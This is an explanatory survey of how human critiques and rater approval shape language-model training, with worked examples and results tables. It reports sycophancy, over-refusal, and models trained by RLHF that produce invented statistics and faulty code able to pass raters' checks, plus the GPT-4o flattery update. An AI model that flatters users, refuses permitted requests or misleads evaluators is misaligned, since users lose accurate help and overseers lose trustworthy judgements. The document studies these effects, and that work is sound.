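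For each answer, three to five raters each wrote a critique of 2 to 10 sentences, and the researchers kept the three critiques that agreed most. A separate group of raters then edited the answers to follow the critiques. The researchers excluded answers from editing if most raters had called them perfect, because there was nothing to improve, or unhelpful, because they would have needed a complete rewrite. This process produced critiques of about 82,000 answers and edits of about 14,000.

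NVIDIA fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.3 70B on the critiques and another on the edits. After a dialogue model writes an answer, the first copy, the critic, writes ten critiques of it. The system drops any that describe the answer as perfect and passes up to three of the others to the second copy, the editor, which writes the final version. Users therefore benefit from the feedback without any change to the dialogue model.

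The researchers replaced or removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed. The dialogue model was NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. Arena Hard contains difficult prompts, and AlpacaEval contains mostly easy ones.

| System | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, no changes | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Nemotron criticises and edits its own answer | 84.6 | 64.6 |
| Trained critic, Nemotron edits | 85.4 | 66.2 |
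| Trained editor without critiques | 84.5 | 67.4 |
| Trained critic and editor, fine-tuning only | 86.4 | 64.4 |
| Trained critic and editor, with reinforcement learning | 87.0 | 62.8 |

On easy prompts, editing helped but critiques did not, and the best system used no critiques. On difficult prompts, only the combination of a trained critic and a trained editor clearly raised the score, and the gain was only 2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points on each score. Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker dialogue model, improved more, from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena Hard. NVIDIA had made both the critic and the editor from this model.

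The score rose further with more attempts. Nemotron reached 91.0 with eight first answers, 16 useful critiques of each, and a reward model to choose the best edited version. Using a newer model to make the choice raised the score to 92.7. Choosing among 16 unedited answers gave 88.5. In a small test, human judges rated the full system's answer better on 16 prompts, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

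Finally, NVIDIA fine-tuned dialogue models on the edited answers, much as Scheurer and colleagues had done with revisions. Nemotron's score rose from 85.0 to 88.4 without using a critic or editor. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but much of that gain probably came from copying Nemotron, which had written the first drafts and was already the stronger model.

### Reward models that explain their choice

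The critiques in HelpSteer3 are also useful for generative reward models. Most reward models return only a number, but a generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique of two answers and then names the better one. Its critique can guide an editor or help a rater check an answer. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever it names the answer that raters preferred. Because it chooses between only two answers, it can easily name the right one for a bad reason.

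*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reward model compares two explanations of the French Revolution. The model rated both accurate and chose the first for its clearer structure. The human critic preferred the same answer, but because the other contained historical errors. A reward model that learns to judge by structure will choose wrongly when the better-organised answer is false.

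The Alibaba researchers estimated how common this is by comparing the main arguments in machine-written critiques with those in the human critiques from HelpSteer3. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters. The mismatch was rare in maths problems, where faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right number.

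They therefore rewarded the critique as well as the choice. A right choice earns 1, plus a bonus, λ, if the critique's main arguments match those in the human critique closely enough. A wrong choice earns 0, even if the critique seems good. Suppose the reward model correctly prefers the tilt explanation of the seasons to the distance explanation. It earns 1 if its reason is that the tilt answer is friendlier, and 1 + λ if it points out, as the human critique does, that Earth is closest to the Sun in January. Training became less stable when the researchers allowed the bonus for wrong choices too.

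GPT-5 mini, a language model, measured how well each critique matched a human one. This method correctly identified sound and flawed critiques 86% of the time on a set of 49 that the researchers had labelled themselves. Without a human critique for comparison, GPT-5 mini was right only 49% of the time. The human critiques therefore added information to the training that GPT-5 mini's judgement alone could not provide.

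Most comparison data has no human critiques, so the researchers trained another model to predict the bonus for it and kept updating that model as the reward model's critiques changed. Giving bonuses only where human critiques existed produced worse results than giving none. The full method raised a 7-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on seven tests from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) A dialogue model trained with this reward model beat one trained with the choice-only version in 52% of cases and lost in 39%, as judged by four language models. The first model's answers were also shorter.

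Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, object that a single similarity score throws away most of what a critique contains. They used 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with human critiques from HelpSteer3. A large language model turned each human critique into a list of key points. A helper model then learned to write such a list from the prompt and the two answers alone, so it could also supply lists for the other 48,000 comparisons. A second helper checks the reward model's critique against the list. If m points are right, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique scores

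q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If two points are right, one is missing and one is wrong, q is 4/7, or 0.57. A wrong choice again scores 0, and a right one scores 1 + λq.

Reinforcement learning stalls when the reward model makes the wrong choice in every attempt at a comparison, because all the rewards are 0. In that case, EnGRICH shows the reward model which key points one of its critiques missed or got wrong, without revealing the right choice, and has it try again. If the new attempt succeeds, training makes the reward model more likely to write the new critique even without being shown those points.

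Gemma 3 12B, a model from Google, averaged 67.4% accuracy on seven tests when the reward depended only on the choice and 70.3% with EnGRICH. With EnGRICH, 17% of right choices came with flawed critiques, compared with 26% for a version without the reward for key points. That version still used the lists for second attempts, so the full effect of the human critiques may be larger. Li and colleagues also tested the Alibaba method on their own data and found almost no gain in accuracy. Gemma scored 67.2%, compared with 67.4% when the reward depended only on the choice, and a smaller model scored 66.3%, compared with 65.9%. The Alibaba researchers used different models and more data, but their gain may not carry over easily to other settings.

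Human critiques thus make the reward model less likely to make the right choice for the wrong reasons, but they don't prevent it. About one in six right choices still had a flawed critique, meaning one that shared too few of the rater's main arguments. Under this measure, a sound argument that the rater overlooked would count against the reward model, and a mistaken one that the rater also made would count in its favour.

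### Learning to answer as if the critique were there

A model usually answers better after reading a critique of its first attempt, but users want a good answer the first time. Reinforcement learning on both attempts together doesn't necessarily produce good first answers, because the model can come to depend on critiques. In 2016, models trained by Li, Miller and colleagues came to depend on their teacher's help in a similar way.

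Song and colleagues used a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from answers it produced with extra information. The model answers a prompt, reads a critique and answers again. Training then raises or lowers the model's probability of giving the second answer when it sees the prompt without the critique. Each second answer is weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the first answers.

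Suppose the model tries a puzzle eight times and solves it twice, so the average reward is 0.25. After reading critiques, it solves the puzzle in all eight second attempts. Each second attempt is weighted by its reward minus the first attempts' average, so a right answer gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and becomes more likely. A wrong answer would get −0.25 and become less likely. The usual method would instead subtract the second attempts' own average, which is 1, and the model would learn nothing from them. Imitating only the right second answers, as in ordinary fine-tuning on revisions, worked less well.

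Their other method trains the model to predict the critique, as Weston's forward prediction does, in addition to earning rewards. It helps most when correct answers are rare. On one kind of puzzle, the untrained model succeeded about once in a thousand attempts, so rewards alone gave it little to learn from, but every failed attempt can receive a critique.

The table gives the share of problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved at the first attempt, without critiques.

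| Training | Logic puzzles about liars | Binary matrix puzzles | School competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 0.1% | 37.6% |
| Rewards only | 37.3% | 12.5% | 52.6% |
| Rewards for both attempts, with critiques | 35.2% | 95.0% | 52.3% |
| Self-distillation | 80.2% | 97.6% | 54.8% |
| Predicting the critique | 88.0% | 97.8% | 56.7% |

Simply including critiques in the conversation helped a lot on the matrix puzzles but not at all on the other two tasks. The new methods did best on all three, but their advantage was small in maths, where the test problems differed more from the training problems. The content of the critiques mattered, because self-distillation did worse when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct.

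Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, don't need a second answer. The model writes one answer and receives feedback on it. It then goes through the same answer again with the feedback in view and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token. The model with the feedback serves as the teacher, and the model without it is the student. For each token,

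credit = log (teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the student has written "Summer is warmer because Earth is" and gives "closer" a probability of 60% and "tilted" 30%. Given the critique that Earth is closest to the Sun in January, the teacher gives "closer" 5% and "tilted" 85%. The credit is −2.5 for "closer" and +1.0 for "tilted". Tokens whose probabilities barely change with the critique get a credit near 0.

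In the researchers' example, a model was asked for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. It wrote one that included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher lowered the probability of only a few tokens in the original answer, although it had not been shown a correct version. Training changes only the student at each step, because otherwise the teacher could reduce the difference between them by learning to ignore the feedback.

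On a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning. It needed only a quarter as many attempts to match the final reinforcement learning score. The gains were larger for larger models, which are better at inferring what feedback implies. A model that cannot relate a critique to its answer will give nearly the same probabilities with and without the critique, and so will learn almost nothing from it.

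None of this feedback came from human raters. Song and colleagues used critiques from a 235-billion-parameter language model to train a much smaller Llama, which may have gained some of the larger model's knowledge through them. Hübotter and colleagues used error messages and failed tests from running the code, and sometimes a correct solution from another attempt. *MulFeRL* (2026), which also tested Hübotter and colleagues' method, used critiques from GPT-4o. Human critiques are less detailed, more varied and sometimes mistaken, so they may not produce gains of the same size.

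### Vague, ignored and mistaken feedback

A critique such as "You are talking nonsense!" expresses disapproval without explaining how to improve the reply. Shi and colleagues tried to filter out such remarks by checking whether the chatbot's next reply resembled the critique, as they expected it to if the critique was usable. The filter kept 62% of the cases, but human judges approved almost the same share of replies with it (41.9%) as without it (41.4%). The classifier that chose among 60 candidate corrections may already have removed most of the poor ones.

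NVIDIA's critic model, trained on human feedback, often described an answer's quality without suggesting any improvement. Only about two of the three critiques given to the editor model were useful. The researchers generated more critiques and put those containing words such as "however" and "lack" first. Increasing the number of useful critiques from 2 to 16 raised the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0.

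A model trained to edit answers using critiques can learn to copy the original answer instead. After supervised fine-tuning alone, NVIDIA's editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critique named an obvious fault. Raters usually keep most of an answer when they edit it, so a model can predict nearly every token of the edited version by copying the original. The researchers then trained a reward model to score good edits above unchanged answers. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the editing model stopped returning exact copies.

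Some of the human editors also ignored the critiques and made the changes they thought were needed. Their edits shortened answers by an average of 122 characters, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. NVIDIA had these tasks redone and used the rejected edits as further examples to train the reward model to give bad edits low scores. It also asked editors to summarise their changes, and a language model removed any critique that the summary didn't address.

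Editing a model's answer can preserve more of its style than writing a correction from scratch, but the edits still reflect raters' habits. Edits made programming answers 782 characters longer on average, probably because raters added comments, explanations and code for unusual cases. An editing model trained on these examples will tend to make similar additions, whether or not a user wants them.

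Mistaken feedback is the least studied of these problems. Shi and colleagues assumed that users meant well and left wrong or hostile feedback to other research. NVIDIA discarded critiques that disagreed with the majority, after finding that the outliers were usually mistaken. This would also discard a correct critique if, for example, four of five raters believed that Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons and only the fifth knew that it doesn't.

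The training methods differ in how far they would spread such an error. Scheurer and colleagues selected the revision that best followed the critique, so a revision that repeated a rater's false explanation would score highly. In Hübotter and colleagues' method, a false critique could shift the teacher's probabilities towards the wrong answer, and the student would learn to match them. Song and colleagues scored the second answer separately, so their training makes revisions that follow bad advice less likely, as long as the score comes from an answer key or a judge who doesn't share the rater's mistake.

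## Which unwanted habits does training on raters' approval produce?

Reinforcement learning strengthens any feature that raters approve of, even one that doesn't improve the answer. A taste that many raters share, such as a liking for long or confident answers, can therefore change how the model answers every question, whereas a false critique can teach it one wrong fact.

### How approval becomes a habit

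*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three measures of an answer: whether it is correct, whether raters approve of it, and how it scores with the reward model or another automatic substitute for raters. Training directly raises only the score. A model can develop an unwanted habit because raters approve of wrong answers, or because the reward model gives high scores to answers that raters would reject. Optimisation then makes either error worse, because the model produces more of the answers that are wrongly rewarded.

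Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for naming the tilt of the Earth's axis, plus 0.01 points for every token. The dialogue model writes four answers to the question about summer:

| Answer | Tokens | Accuracy points | Length points | Score | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, names the tilt | 200 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | +1.25 |
| Long, blames distance | 200 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | +0.25 |
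| Short, names the tilt | 50 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| Short, blames distance | 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.25 |

Many reinforcement learning algorithms compare each score with the average for the prompt, here 1.75, and make answers that score above it more likely. Training would therefore make the long wrong answer more likely and the short right one less likely. A developer who tested this reward model on pairs of equal length would not notice the problem, because the right answer would always score higher. Length points are also easier to get than accuracy points. A model that has never learned about the tilt can't get the accuracy point, but it can gain a full point on any question by adding 100 tokens.

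### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in Llama models with 7 billion parameters, using three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, raters chose between answers to open-ended questions. The Stack Exchange comparisons came from users' upvotes on a group of question-and-answer websites. RLCD involved no human judgement, because a program generated good and bad answers by adding instructions such as a request for unhelpful output.

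| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared scores before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored almost no better after training than before. Length mattered less on Stack Exchange, partly because answers there were already close to the maximum length when training began.

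The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, the length reward is 0.5 for a 78-token answer and 1 for a 156-token answer. Models trained on this reward beat the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models simulating raters, and they may also have favoured length. That can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained models. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to add description instead.

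Most of the length bias arose in the reward model, which exaggerated a mild tendency in the data. The longer answer won only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons. If length were the only information, the Bradley-Terry formula would give the longer answer a reward lead of just 0.23. During training, the reward model learned little from most pairs. In most of the pairs it predicted confidently, the longer answer had won, and nearly all of its confident mistakes favoured the longer answer.

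Human raters contribute to the bias toward longer answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers' ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive. But RLCD's data, which was produced without human raters, had the strongest length bias, so replacing people with a program does not remove the problem.

Singhal and colleagues tried several remedies, but none worked on every dataset. One was to discard comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack Exchange, this reduced the average answer to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred the new model to the ordinary RLHF model in 57% of cases. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and on RLCD the correlation between its scores and length was still 0.62. Another remedy trained the reward model to score an answer to the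 prompt above an answer to a different prompt, even one that had won its own comparison. This weakened the correlation with length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. The resulting dialogue model's answers on WebGPT fell from 230 tokens to 139 with almost no loss of quality, but on RLCD they became longer and worse. A stronger KL penalty also shortened answers on WebGPT, but made them worse.

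Length still affects training in more recent experiments. In 2026, Oprea and Bâra analysed reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons and found that length alone had a weak effect, but that combinations of features such as length and toxicity influenced what the models learned. A fixed deduction per token may therefore miss part of the bias. Answers also became less concise in a 2026 experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, which used rubrics rather than comparisons. Human critiques may help, since the reward model that Alibaba's researchers trained on them led to shorter answers.

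### A confident tone

An answer's tone changes how many errors raters notice, and it is harder to correct for than length, which developers can measure in tokens. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers rate answers from 1 to 5 and another group mark whether each answer had each of ten kinds of fault. The answers were news summaries, product descriptions and instructions for everyday tasks. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

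The researchers then added hidden instructions that made the models respond either cautiously or authoritatively. Since these instructions could change how many errors the models actually made, the researchers themselves checked a sample of the answers. The table excludes refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Raters marked a factual error | Researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
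| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the authoritative ones, while the researchers' own checks found the reverse. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks were not neutral, and the cautious answers were shorter and so contained fewer claims. But these reasons do not easily explain a gap as wide as that between 2.2% and 24.6%. Raters were instructed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took under three minutes.

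Here the raters themselves misjudge the responses, before any reward model is involved. Rule labels don't avoid this problem, because the tone misled raters even when they were answering a specific question about factual errors. The tone here came from an instruction, not from the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. Assertiveness and overall ratings had a correlation of 0.68, but good answers may sound more assertive. At the same level of quality, raters found Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, trained with reinforcement learning, more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores. The two models differ in size, maker and training data, so Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary.

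Asking raters to check an answer for specific errors before rating it overall may help a little. The overall ratings of people who did this reflected those errors more closely than the ratings of people who judged only overall quality. Hosking and colleagues also suggest using trained raters and combining several people's judgements, but they did not test either idea.

Style can also mislead language models used as raters. One example is self-praise, which Rezaei and colleagues tried to counter in 2025 by adding criteria during training. Tripathi and colleagues found the same year that ratings are harder to manipulate than comparisons, but ratings are still not safe, since overall ratings in Hosking and colleagues' experiment also rose with assertiveness.

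### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy, such as confirming a user's belief that summer is warm because we're closer to the Sun. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user objected to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

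To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected for helpfulness. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted the formula

P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and α is the weight of the feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same comparisons.

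Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Because raters rewarded both, an answer that agreed with the user could beat a more truthful one that had no other advantage.

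The raters in this dataset were judging replies to their own messages, so they may have enjoyed the agreement. Sharma and colleagues removed that motive in a second experiment, which used 266 misconceptions attributed to a fictional user. Crowdworkers compared a persuasive answer that supported the user's mistake with one that corrected it and explained why. They could not look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise as false. A rater who shares a misconception would choose the sycophantic answer in good faith, so some sycophancy can come from raters' lack of knowledge rather than a wish for flattery.

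The reward model for Claude 2, which had learned to judge helpfulness from human comparisons, made similar errors. It scored persuasive agreement above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction also explained the mistake, agreement scored higher only 45% of the time, even on the hardest misconceptions.

Optimising answers with a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. The researchers used Claude 2's reward model to choose among up to 32 answers written by a different model. Some forms of sycophancy, including giving in to a user's suggested answer, decreased as the number of answers grew. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased praise and the repetition of users' mistakes increased. Sycophancy was already present before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

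Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's agreement to it, before each conversation that the reward model scored. The highest-scoring answers were then less sycophantic, without any new feedback from raters. The researchers also tested the original reward model, without the added request, on the hardest misconceptions, using 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. It picked an answer that supported the misconception about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would still have done so about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the answers corrected the user.

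Sycophancy has persisted in newer models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, from pretraining through to release. The habit of dropping a stated answer when a user objects was largely absent from models that had only been pretrained, but every version with further training had it. When the objection named a different answer, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Models giving way out of real doubt should have kept the firm answers more often. The further training included supervised fine-tuning as well as learning from preferences, so the finding does not show that raters' comparisons alone cause the habit. Those comparisons also do not explain every case. OpenAI trained the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025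 partly on ordinary users' verdicts.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five ways researchers measure sycophancy and point out that research has not yet examined whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. A model that changes its answer after an objection may be flattering the user, or it may be treating the objection as evidence. Tests with known answers, such as those by Sharma and colleagues, can at least show that the change made the answer worse.

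### Refusing too much

Early in its work on RLHF, Anthropic found that many of its models gave the same exaggerated responses to sensitive questions. Some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) attributes this largely to how Anthropic collected comparisons.

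Raters did two separate tasks. In the first, they asked the model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In the second, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, so that the researchers could explore the model's weaknesses. The researchers reversed this second set of choices for training, so a refusal such as "I can't answer that" ranked above a reply that helped to plan a robbery.

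The best reply to a harmful request might explain why it is harmful and try to change the user's mind. But the data contained almost no such replies after the first turn of a conversation, because raters had kept steering the model towards worse behaviour. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid but saw few examples of anything better than a refusal. Refusing is also easy to learn, since the model only has to recognise a harmful request. During reinforcement learning, the model's harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness scores stayed within the usual range. The researchers concluded that they had optimised harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little.

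*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from Anthropic, gives a blunter explanation, that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. After one objectionable question, the older assistant could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. The two explanations are compatible, because raters could prefer a refusal without liking it if they found the alternative more harmful. When Hosking and colleagues instead asked about overall quality, raters penalised refusals of reasonable requests more than any other fault. The same kind of feedback can therefore encourage or discourage refusals, depending on what raters are asked and which responses they can choose from.

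Anthropic first tried using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which partly solved the problem. The researchers also planned to have raters choose the best reply to a harmful request instead of the worst. In Constitutional AI, they replaced raters' judgements of harm with a language model's. The model criticised and revised its own replies using about ten written principles, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revisions. A language model then compared pairs of replies against the principles. The researchers used these comparisons, and human comparisons for helpfulness, to train the reward model for reinforcement learning.

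The resulting assistant explained its objections instead of avoiding the subject, and crowdworkers judged it less harmful than the older models at the same level of helpfulness. But the researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. They had also changed both the source of the feedback and the standard for a good reply, so the experiment doesn't show how much human raters would have improved the model if they had followed the new standard during training.

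Other developers' models had the same habit. When Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B Chat how to make sloe gin, it warned that this might be illegal or dangerous and advised against it. In 2026, Oprea and Bâra gave reward models an explicit marker for refusals and found that the marker alone had only a weak effect on scores. The scores depended more on whether a reply handled safety in a supportive way than on isolated words. This is encouraging, but the reward models were trained on Anthropic's existing comparisons, and the study did not measure how often current assistants refuse harmless requests.

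### Wrong answers that convince raters

Raters can often recognise a long or evasive answer, but they find it harder to notice that a model has become better at defending false claims. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF can have this effect. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Raters, who could also read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and raters, who could write tests and run it, had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers with relevant experience, and the ten for programming were students with experience in Python. Raters earned more money for correct judgements.

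The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model learned from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. Another learned from comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers to their own prompts. There weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests available. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Each model answered 250 questions before and after training, and raters judged the results.

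| | Reading, judgements of arguments | Reading, Chatbot Arena comparisons | Programming, simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

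Approval rose in every case, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The last two rows include only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they show that its wrong answers had become more convincing. With the first reward model, raters did worse than chance.

Raters had not become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained, and their time on the programs rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the reward, made more errors after training. The models' arguments had become more consistent, with better-chosen quotations and more believable invented evidence. One model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Faulty programs became harder to read and often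 passed every test that raters wrote, although they failed more thorough ones.

As a check, the researchers also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose and the remaining errors misled raters far less often, so reinforcement learning doesn't produce convincing errors under every reward. The problem arose when models could earn rewards without being right and raters couldn't find the errors in time. Unhurried feedback didn't prevent it, since the first reward model had learned from people with unlimited time. In programming, the reward came from automatic tests, so that result is only indirect evidence about human feedback. The automatic rewards did correlate with raters' judgements, at 0.59 compared with 0.63 between two raters.

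Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' skill or test more detailed kinds of feedback, so their experiment does not show whether either would help. Skill did matter when Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to check rubrics in 2026. A stronger checker gave far fewer undeserved rewards, though it still gave some.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues does not show that the models intended to deceive anyone. An argument with invented statistics earns a higher score whether or not anything inside the model represents the statistics as false, so training can make such arguments more common without any plan to mislead. The researchers' term "unintended" refers to the developers, who had not set out to train a misleading model. In earlier studies, researchers had produced misleading behaviour on purpose with special instructions, training data or rewards.

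The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code in response to a trigger, but it did little better than chance on the programming model trained with simple tests. The detector may have failed because the model had no deceptive intent, or because it was built to detect the wrong pattern.

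## What happens when the raters are ordinary users?

The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment had several minutes for each answer and earned more when they judged it correctly. Someone who presses thumbs-up in a chatbot has no such incentive to check. A user who asks why summer is warmer than winter probably doesn't know the answer, so they would have trouble noticing a wrong explanation. But users know things that a paid rater can only guess, such as what they meant by the question and whether the code ran on their computer.

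Unlike paid raters, users decide when to give feedback. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer and 900 are satisfied with it. If 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the other 100 rate it, the developer receives nine thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down, which makes an answer that most people liked look bad.

Users also have a stake in the answer. Someone about to quit a job in anger may approve of a chatbot that calls the plan brave, while a stranger reading the same conversation would see bad advice.

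### What users do next

Users of BlenderBot 3 seldom pressed either feedback button. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) instead looked for implicit feedback on 3.1 million of its replies from August 2022 to January 2023. They labelled each reply good or bad according to what the user did next: whether the user wrote back, whether the message met a minimum length of 5 or 20 words, and whether its tone was positive or joyful. For tone, they also required at least 5 words, because very short messages were hard to classify and could mean that the user had lost interest.

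The researchers trained a classifier to predict each label from the conversation so far. BlenderBot then generated 20 possible replies, and the classifier chose one. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with those from the ordinary BlenderBot. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to judge whether replies were controversial or unfriendly, and its judgements matched theirs over 90% of the time. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

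| Signal used to choose replies | Lead over ordinary BlenderBot | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User wrote back | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive or neutral, at least 5 words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Positive, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
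| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The first three signals are substitutes for the length of the conversation. The researchers also tried the number of later messages, but could not train a useful classifier on it. Choosing replies that kept people writing made controversial replies more common but did not make BlenderBot better liked. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial replies provoke the user into answering. A long message can also be a tirade, which still counts as a success under the 20-word signal. Choosing for positive reactions made controversial replies less common, and choosing for joy halved their share.

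The percentages move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies per version. At that sample size, the fall from 17% to 8.5% is unlikely to be chance, the rise to 24.5% is borderline, and the rise in unfriendly replies could easily be chance. The researchers only selected among replies, and reinforcement learning on the same signals could push the chatbot further towards provocation.

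Crowdworkers liked the 20-word version best, although more of its replies were unfriendly, so an overall preference can hide a fault like this. Training for positive reactions is also risky, because a user can be delighted by a false answer. Pang and colleagues add that avoiding controversy may stop people from discussing serious matters such as injustice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

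OpenAI's short notice that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), described the training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several weighted reward signals, which cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The short notice lists these ratings among the company's ordinary tools, so OpenAI may have used them differently before, but neither account explains what changed.

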